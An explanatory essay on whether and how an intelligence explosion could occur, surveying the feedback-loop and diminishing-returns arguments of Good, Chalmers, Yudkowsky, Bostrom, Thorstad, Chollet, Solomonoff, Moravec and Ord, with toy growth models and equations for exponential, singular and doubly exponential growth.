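# How an intelligence explosion might happen, and whether not knowing the mechanism is a reason to reject it

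## What an intelligence explosion is, and what may be unknown about it

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up the improvement of AI so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The idea has become a practical question because AI companies now delegate much of their research to AI. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

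Fast progress alone does not meet the definition. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that AI software efficiency, the performance developers get from a given amount of computing power, doubles about every six months. At that pace efficiency quadruples every year, which is very fast by the standards of most industries, but the pace itself does not increase. Chan and colleagues call the progress of the last few years rapid but largely steady, and an explosion would break with that pattern. At ten times the present pace, for instance, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

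Some economists use the term more narrowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is presumably possible only in a mathematical model. It calls the more realistic event self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to make progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute (computing power).

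Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, whether or not progress explodes as a result. Here too usage varies. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions of this and related terms from nearly thirty publications. Jack Clark of Anthropic alone supplies two: a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies compounds. In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists explain that they stopped using the phrase as a technical term because of this confusion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the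 gains soon taper off. This inclusive sense has the advantage of not settling by definition what people disagree about. In that sense recursive self-improvement is already happening, and an intelligence explosion is one thing it might lead to.

A general economic speed-up is different from an intelligence explosion. Cunningham's survey includes a common threshold for "explosive growth", a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. Output could grow that fast without any machine improving another. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of an economy that runs software copies of human brains as workers, where output might double within months although no worker is smarter than a person. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century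 of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even without a software feedback loop. Conversely, Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become very good at improving algorithms but not much better at the wider range of work that the economy pays for.

### The feedback loop and diminishing returns

In an AI feedback loop, an improvement in AI speeds up later improvements. Chan and colleagues describe a version in which better AI systems do research faster and in greater numbers, which amounts to a larger research staff, and so produce still better systems. Many other technologies have feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. AI may differ in how much of the work the loop covers. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the process, until at full automation it speeds up all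 of it.

Diminishing returns work against the loop. Each further improvement tends to take more research effort than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more research labour just to keep progress at the same rate. A loop can therefore exist and have very little effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth."

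A toy model from Forethought shows how an intelligence explosion could happen even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose that one AI system can do every task in AI research, that it writes one paper a month, and that papers are the only form of progress. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. If it takes six, the two systems need three months, and progress has slowed. If it takes four, they need two months, the same as before. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and progress has sped up. Ideas have become harder to find in all three cases, because the second doubling takes more papers than the first.

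| Case | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 … | 2, 3, 4.5 … | about 19 years |
| Steady growth | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 2, 2 … | 20 months |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 2, 1.5, 1.1 … | about 7.5 months |

Ten doublings make a roughly thousandfold gain, so a modest difference in how fast papers accumulate determines whether that gain takes most of a year or most of a generation.

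The same contest fits into one equation, dA/dt = kA^p. Here A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. A 1% rise in A raises the rate of improvement by about p%. (Ord writes the exponent as r, but most other authors use r for a different quantity, so p is the safer letter.) There are three regimes:

- With p below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls, and each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0 the growth is a straight line.
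- With p equal to 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. A population of animals grows like this when births and deaths stay in proportion to its size.
- With p above 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises and the doublings get shorter. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which marks where the equation must fail as a description of anything real.

In each regime, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. The toy model's fizzle corresponds to a p of about 0.4 and its explosion to about 1.4.

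The exponent p describes the shape of growth, which is different from its speed. A process with p above 1 might start so slowly, or stop so soon, that it never compresses years of progress into months. A fizzle can also be fast at first. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, yet capability still grows about thirtyfold in the first year. Cunningham and colleagues expect p to change as the process runs into shortages of data, compute or human judgement, so acceleration now does not guarantee acceleration later.

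Economists usually derive the exponent from two quantities that they can try to estimate from past research. Lambda (λ) measures how much more research gets done when researchers are added. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the work done, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. When r is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice the research effort of the last one, but the automated workforce has also doubled, so the doublings keep an even pace. They speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

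That reading of r holds only if AI does all of the research and nothing else limits it. As long as people do the research, r can be well above 1 without progress accelerating, because better AI does not increase the number of human researchers.

A further difficulty is that nobody has settled what A should measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale can therefore change the apparent value of p. The toy model avoids this problem by counting only efficiency. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to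 believe, and the paper's alternative is to track separately the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and how much research it gets from a unit of compute on those tasks.

### Three things that may be unknown

Someone who says that nobody knows how an intelligence explosion would happen could mean any of three unknowns, and resolving one would not settle the others. First, it may be unclear which path events would take. Ord's list of possible loops includes AI that designs better chips, AI that makes its successor cheaper to train, and AI that rewrites the software tools around a model without changing the model itself. Second, the path may be clear, but not which tasks AI would take over, in what order, and what would then limit the rest. Third, people may understand how the process would work but not know whether the gains would outpace diminishing returns.

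Staff at the leading AI companies in 2026 can be fairly sure which path they are on, because they are the ones automating software research. They can be less sure how it works. METR calls the step from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which research tasks are likely to stay hard to automate.

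Yudkowsky also gives an example of the opposite case, in which the mechanism is known but the result is uncertain. It is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces (unrelated to the constant k in the growth equation). The physics is the same whether k is slightly below 1 or slightly above it, but the neutron count levels off below 1 and grows without limit above it. Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and the count rose and levelled off after each one until a further step brought k to 1.0006. The count then kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi had calculated the threshold beforehand. A physicist who understood fission just as well but had not done that calculation could not have said which step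 would cross it. The example shows that a correct account of the steps may reveal little about the outcome, though Yudkowsky stresses that he is not arguing by analogy that AI will behave like uranium. Research on AI software now arguably also has a known mechanism and an uncertain result, since the loop is easy to describe but two of the three published ranges for r that Chan and colleagues report run from below 1 to above it.

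Someone can also be confident about the gains without knowing the path. Yudkowsky presents one argument that starts from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence do not seem to have become drastically harder to get. And an AI, unlike a brain, could reinvest its gains in more hardware, higher speed or better algorithms. A reader persuaded by this argument will expect high returns without knowing which of the three would come first. The evidence is rather indirect, since it comes from evolution rather than engineering, and Yudkowsky calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified" before defending a longer one.

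### Four responses to not knowing

One response is to reject the hypothesis because nobody can say how an intelligence explosion would happen. This differs from rejecting it on evidence. Yudkowsky sketches the case for an "intelligence fizzle", in which most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for each further gain, so self-improvement soon stalls. Anyone who rejects the hypothesis on those grounds is relying on a definite view about diminishing returns rather than on ignorance of the mechanism.

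Suspending judgement is a weaker position, and METR's researchers come close to it. They examined the possible bottlenecks, found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This conclusion describes the state of the evidence. It does not imply even odds or justify planning as though the chance were zero, although in practice people who don't know whether an acceleration will happen may decide they needn't prepare for one.

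While these two responses are about what to believe, the other two are about what to do, and a person can combine them with suspended judgement or with each other. One is to study the question. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that existing claims rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments are the remedy. A commenter on their post wondered whether it would be better to look at the actual tasks AI would have to take over and the obstacles to doing so. The disagreement seems to be partly about which kind of ignorance to address first.

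The remaining response, which Chan and colleagues favor, is to act before the answer is known. They grant that much is uncertain, but they expect progress during an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare in advance. They first ask for more visibility into AI companies, possibly through compulsory reporting. The reports would also provide the information needed for better estimates of r, because they would cover how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

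## The first argument: a machine that designs a better machine

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines could think, it would probably not take them long to outstrip people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 text by I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers. The version people still quote came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The argument then takes four lines:

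1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, by steps that do not peter out.
4. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion.

Good wrote out every line of the argument except the third, in place of which he wrote only "unquestionably". The whole claim about growth depends on that missing line. The first two lines support only a single improvement. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can build something better than itself. These lines don't establish how large any later improvement would be. If each one were much smaller than the last, machine intelligence would level off slightly above where it started.

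Good also assumed a more capable machine than his argument needs. Yudkowsky points out that a machine could be excellent at designing AI and still be bad at charming people. He expects that, if an intelligence explosion is possible at all, many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working on computer science would be enough to start one. Writing in 2013, he guessed that the true threshold was well below that, but far above the programs then used to make other programs run faster.

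### Three premises and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

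1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", explained below. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for progress much slower than years' worth in months. Chalmers chose these periods to be conservative and thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps.

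The case for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution, which is unintelligent, has already produced human-level intelligence once. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a learning algorithm, they can easily extend the method by improving the algorithm or training for longer. Other methods are not easy to extend. For example, biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence all the time, but getting better at reproduction does not produce geniuses.

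Good's argument leaves out the third premise, which Chalmers supports by induction. Suppose AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+ system, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create another that is smarter by at least δ, enough steps will reach AI++. Each step relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

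The outcome depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 49th is over a hundred times as capable as the starting point. If the gains start at 10% but halve each time, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Even if each gain is 95% as large as the one before, capability levels off at about seven times the starting level.

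Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected in roughly this way, arguing that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the definitions exclude shrinking gains, since a system only counts as the next one if it is smarter by at least δ. This is formally correct, but it leaves open whether the next system can exist. Chalmers accepts that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on the original article focused on it.

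There is little positive evidence for the thesis. Chalmers suggests that a 10% gain in relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) gives two good replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it is odd to call the gap in design ability small when its results were so large.

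The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. One way to avoid this problem is to make the argument without referring to intelligence. Suppose that some capacity G, perhaps programming ability, improves the ability to create systems with more G, and that another capacity H, perhaps scientific reasoning, rises with G. Then G can explode, and H will increase too. This version names something people could test, but it can also fail in another way, because programming might improve enormously without much effect on the abilities people care about.

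Defeaters are anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. They include disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest in building successors, and deliberate prevention. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, such as people or AI+ systems deciding that further progress is a bad idea. Diminishing returns are a "structural obstacle" rather than a defeater. They would mean that the systems never had the capacity, so the qualification "absent defeaters" does not protect the third premise from them.

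### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky recast the proportionality thesis as a question about investment, asking how large the return is when an AI, or a population of AIs, uses its thinking to find ways to produce more thinking. Separating this question from whether anyone would want to stop the process avoids a circular debate, in which someone says that regulation makes the returns irrelevant and, when challenged on that, says that the returns are too low to need regulation.

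The nuclear reactor from the previous section illustrates this question, with k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, as the return. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Growth had to wait for these late neutrons, so the count took two minutes to double. If the other neutrons had reached the same k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether a reaction sustains itself, while the time between generations largely determines how fast it grows. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer quick investments, such as rewriting its own code or renting more computers, over slow ones such as building chip factories.

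The analogy has limits, though. With k fixed above 1, neutrons increase exponentially, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of exactly 1, so crossing k = 1 is an easier condition to meet than acceleration, which requires p above 1. An AI might also look for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium does nothing about a control rod. And the analogy gives no evidence about which side of the threshold the returns on AI research are on.

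For that, Yudkowsky relies mainly on human evolution. The short version, given in the previous section, compares how long successive steps took: about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, then 1.8 million to *Homo sapiens*. An obvious objection is that the steps may not be equally large. The longer version has more to offer:

- Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and use about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, more efficient brains should have shrunk to save energy. They grew, which suggests that better "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable.
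- A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and takes around 875 generations to do so in a population of half a million. At 0.3% it has a tenth of the chance and takes ten times as long. If improvements to the brain had become drastically less valuable, evolution would have nearly stopped making them.
- If each advance had been much harder than the last, other species should have been catching up while our ancestors struggled with the next one. Instead one species got far ahead.

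Together these are decent evidence against a barrier between ape and human intelligence, and against the view that each step up requires exponentially more hardware. They are weaker evidence about growth. Natural selection may have acted more and more strongly on brains, in which case equal periods of time contain unequal amounts of selection. Yudkowsky grants this but replies that the value of individual mutations still cannot have fallen very far. Another difficulty is that much of what separates people from chimpanzees may come from language and shared knowledge. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, a smarter machine could not get a similar gain by crossing it again.

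The largest gap is between evolution and self-improvement. Early humans did not design their descendants' brains, so the fossil record contains no feedback loop of this kind. Yudkowsky has to add one by supposing that the difficulty of each improvement stays the same while the AI's own ability sets the pace. If steady effort produces steady gains in ability, and research effort rises in proportion to ability, growth is exponential and p equals 1. A higher p requires better than steady returns. Yudkowsky reads the record of brain sizes as linear or moderately faster than linear, but allows that increasing selection on brains could explain the upward bend. On this simple calculation, his evidence puts an AI close to the threshold for acceleration rather than far above it. His expectation of a sudden explosion needs more support, which he finds in the speed of computers, the inefficiency of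 human thinking and the design changes that engineers can make and evolution cannot.

His article also allows for a middle outcome, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. Many AIs would share their improvements through trade, none would get far ahead, and the world economy's growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until output took between a month and a year to double. Returns on reinvestment would be positive, but no machine would be designing its successor in isolation.

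### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same contest into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad sets it out, the rate at which intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is close to a definition, so the substantive question is how the two quantities change as intelligence, I, increases.

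| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | A straight line (p = 0) |
| Rises in proportion to I | Rises in proportion to I | A straight line (p = 0) |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Exponential (p = 1) |
| Rises in proportion to I | Falls in proportion to 1/I | Infinite at a finite date (p = 2) |

Bostrom's most dramatic case resembles the last row. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. This case assumes that human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the AI's own contribution starts equal to the human one and rises with its intelligence. The key assumption is that intelligence gets easier to increase as it grows.

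Bostrom drew this assumption from Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If roughly constant effort, helped by better software, has doubled capacity at regular intervals, then adding a unit of capacity must have taken less and less effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

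This correction weakens the argument less than it first appears to. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, so a chip gained around two million times as many transistors per year at the end as at the beginning. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so recalcitrance per transistor fell enormously. The objection therefore also depends on Thorstad's further claim that intelligence does not rise in proportion to the number of transistors. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the same history shows recalcitrance rising eighteenfold, and Bostrom's formula no longer gives even exponential growth. The dispute is thus largely about how to measure intelligence, the same problem of scale that Chalmers ran into.

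Bostrom also suggested that recalcitrance might be low for a time if an AI could read far more text, run on more hardware, or benefit from a single decisive insight into software. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but sees no reason to expect them to keep producing gains for long enough, and he thinks the third only restates the hope of an explosion. That seems fair, because each could produce a jump without starting a process that sustains itself.

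### Four reasons for growth to slow

Thorstad argues against a demanding hypothesis, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he also gives four specific reasons for doubt.

One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and says that replacing human researchers with AI does not help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. This seriously challenges the proportionality thesis, which must hold over dozens of generations. It does not refute the thesis by itself, because each generation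 also brings more and better researchers to the harder problems, as in the toy model of the previous section. The objection also shows that what Bostrom calls recalcitrance probably rises at some point, but not whether optimization power rises faster.

The second reason is bottlenecks. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, perfecting everything else makes it at most ten times faster. Recursive self-improvement could stall in the same way on one slow activity, such as building a factory. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would jump once the easy parts were done. This is a strong argument against sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a briefer explosion, because even a tenfold speed-up would meet the definition.

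Physical limits must also stop the process eventually. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, pushing more energy through them risks overheating, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers can accept this because he counts shortages of resources among his defeaters, the conditions under which his conclusion does not apply. But that exception also makes his conclusion less informative about what will actually happen. Limits set by the laws of physics would damage his argument more if they capped intelligence near the human level, but he sees little reason to think that evolution happened to stop just short of the maximum. Bostrom's curve cannot reach infinity, but its limit could still be high.

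The remaining reason is that intelligence seems to rise more slowly than its inputs. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is probably the strongest of the four objections to Bostrom, because his derivation relies on a hardware trend. It is a problem for Chalmers only if smarter systems improve their successors mainly by adding hardware.

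They may not have to. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a later program called Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 3,200 with roughly a fifth of the computing power, so better software had more than made up for weaker hardware. Whether the improvement counts as slow also depends on the scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings showed. To count against Thorstad, evidence would have to show that research ability itself keeps rising in proportion to the effort AI puts into it, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts show that.

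### Does intelligence belong to a single machine?

The AI researcher François Chollet attacked a different assumption in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In Good's argument, intelligence is something a machine has and can increase by redesigning itself. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, tools and books. He held that an individual brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, though civilization as a whole can. He considered science the closest existing example of a self-improving system, and argued that its progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the additional effort.

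In a reply published the same year, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees raised by people do not become scientists, so brains must account for much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chollet had also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world is one very orderly case, in which some minds do far better than others across a wide range of tasks.

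The example of science is harder to settle. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2013 that people made all known technological progress with essentially the same brains, so history cannot show what happens when the researchers themselves improve. This is a good reason not to project the past rate of science onto AI, but it does not remove Chollet's bottlenecks. If progress depends mostly on experiments, equipment and the work of many other people, a cleverer designer will spend much of its time waiting for them.

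### The missing engineering

None of these versions specifies how a machine would produce a better one. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which now looks like a sound guess, but of its successors he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Chalmers's argument requires only that the proportionality thesis hold for some type of system, so he doesn't have to say which. Optimization power and recalcitrance are totals, so they don't show whether the effort went into training methods, chip design or brain scans.

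Because the argument is so general, it can survive changes in technology, but it is also easy to apply too widely. Chalmers recalls a teacher at a talk in Berkeley who offered a parallel version. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, partly because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and partly because every pupil still has a human brain. AI design may well escape those limits, because developers can copy an AI, run it faster or rebuild it. That depends on how much each of these changes would speed up the next one.

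## Faster machines that shorten the next cycle

Running an AI faster is the easiest of these changes to model. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and that AI systems then take over the design work. The first doubling still takes two years. The AI systems then run on computers twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, at which point the model has gone through infinitely many doublings and speed is infinite.

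Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the AI researcher Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. It is independent of Good's argument, since computers could get faster without the engineers running on them getting smarter. The two arguments can also be combined. If each generation were 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, infinitely many generations would fit into the same four years, and both intelligence and speed would go to infinity.

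The series of halvings is a later simplification that Yudkowsky wrote down in 1996. Solomonoff's own equations assume that someone spends a fixed sum on AI hardware every year, which increases the number of digital computer scientists rather than the speed of each one. The price of computing halves every four years when only people work on it, and falls faster as the combined human and artificial research community grows. If a year's budget buys machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the number of digital scientists in the model becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. A hundredfold smaller budget makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from later purchases at much lower prices.

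Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected growth by a factor of at least 100 instead. He also identified the weakest assumption, which was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and the belief that they would find more was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

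The loop also depends on the researchers themselves running on the improved machines. In a thought experiment from *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Intel's chip engineers get far faster computers, but the doubling time for chips falls only from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because the engineers still think at the same speed.

### How much faster each generation must be

The argument works with a weaker assumption than doubling. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) modelled computers that produce the knowledge used to make computers faster. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. The square is a plausible assumption because it follows if knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number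 of computers.

Four years later, Moravec looked for the exact dividing line in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). Ord makes the result easier to see by restating it in terms of generations of machines. In each row below, the first generation takes two years to design, and faster machines shorten the design time of later generations.

| Speed of the nth generation | Years per generation | Total for infinitely many generations |
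|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | No limit |
| n times the first | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 … | No limit |
| n² times the first | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 … | 3.3 years |
| Double the previous one | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |

When the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, a million generations take less than 29 years. The total time still grows without limit as generations are added, so speed is finite at every date. A speed-up of n^1.01 would make the total time finite, but n × log(n) would not, and neither would n × log(n) × log(log(n)), however many further logarithms one adds. A trend much weaker than Moore's law would therefore produce a singularity in the model, provided that it never stopped.

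### Growth between exponential and infinite

The same reasoning explains why the standard growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, reaches infinity whenever p is above 1. Its doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so they add up to a finite total, just as 2 + 1 + ½ + … does. If the first doubling takes a year, capability becomes infinite after 2 years when p is 2, after 15 years when p is 1.1 and after about 145 years when p is 1.01. As Moravec noted, the date moves later as the exponent approaches 1 but stays finite as long as the exponent is above 1. Ord calls such growth singular.

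This seems to leave nothing between exponential and singular growth. Ord shows that the gap comes from the form of the equation, because nothing requires the rate of improvement to be a power of A. In the general case, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that keeps the rate positive. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

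Growth is singular when this integral is finite. Growth that eventually outruns every exponential needs something weaker, namely that f(A)/A rises without limit.

The rule dA/dt = A log A meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. If capability starts at 2 and first doubles in a year, the second doubling takes about seven months, the third five months and the tenth less than two. The times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so capability does not reach infinity in any finite time. After T years it has doubled 2^T − 1 times, which is 7 times after three years and 1,023 times after ten. This growth is doubly exponential and eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential.

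Such a rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly with A, in proportion to its logarithm. Ord later discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same equation, partly because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of rules behaves like this, and even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth outside that range. Without further argument, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity would be little more than a curiosity.

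Ed Felten had already noted that growth can be faster than exponential without a literal singularity, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Ord adds a reason to expect that kind of growth from real feedback loops.

### Loops that take time

A differential equation assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl gets louder in steps. For AI, each step may last months or years. The time taken by one trip around the loop is the generation time, which the late neutrons lengthened in Fermi's reactor.

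Suppose each run of the loop takes six months and adds A² to capability, starting from A = 1. Capability then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. The continuous equation with the same rule (p = 2) reaches infinity at six months. The version with steps never does, because by any given date the loop has run a finite number of times and each run has added a finite amount. The same holds if the runs get shorter but never drop below some minimum length.

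The singularity still doesn't occur even if AI companies run many projects at once, so that improvements arrive continuously rather than twice a year. If today's rate of improvement depends on capability six months ago, the rates for the next six months are already settled, and all of them are finite. Capability must therefore still be finite at the end of those six months, and the same argument applies to the next six.

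A singularity therefore requires loops that keep shrinking towards zero. Ord's theorem states how fast they must shrink. Let Tₙ be the time the nth loop takes and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

If the loop times do not add up to a finite number, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the total gain is bounded, capability stays bounded however many loops there are. If the times add up to a finite number and the total gain is unbounded, infinitely many loops finish before some date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

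Capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the loop times have a finite sum and the total gain has no bound, and exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the loops last 1 month, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two months it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the loop times have no finite sum. If the nth loop instead lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability, the loops get shorter only slightly faster than before, and each one achieves less than the last. But the times add up to about 101 months and the total gain has no bound, so capability reaches infinity in under eight and a half years.

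That second process also illustrates how unphysical a singularity is. By the time capability has risen by 100 units, a loop lasts around 10⁻³⁷ seconds, far less time than light takes to cross an atomic nucleus.

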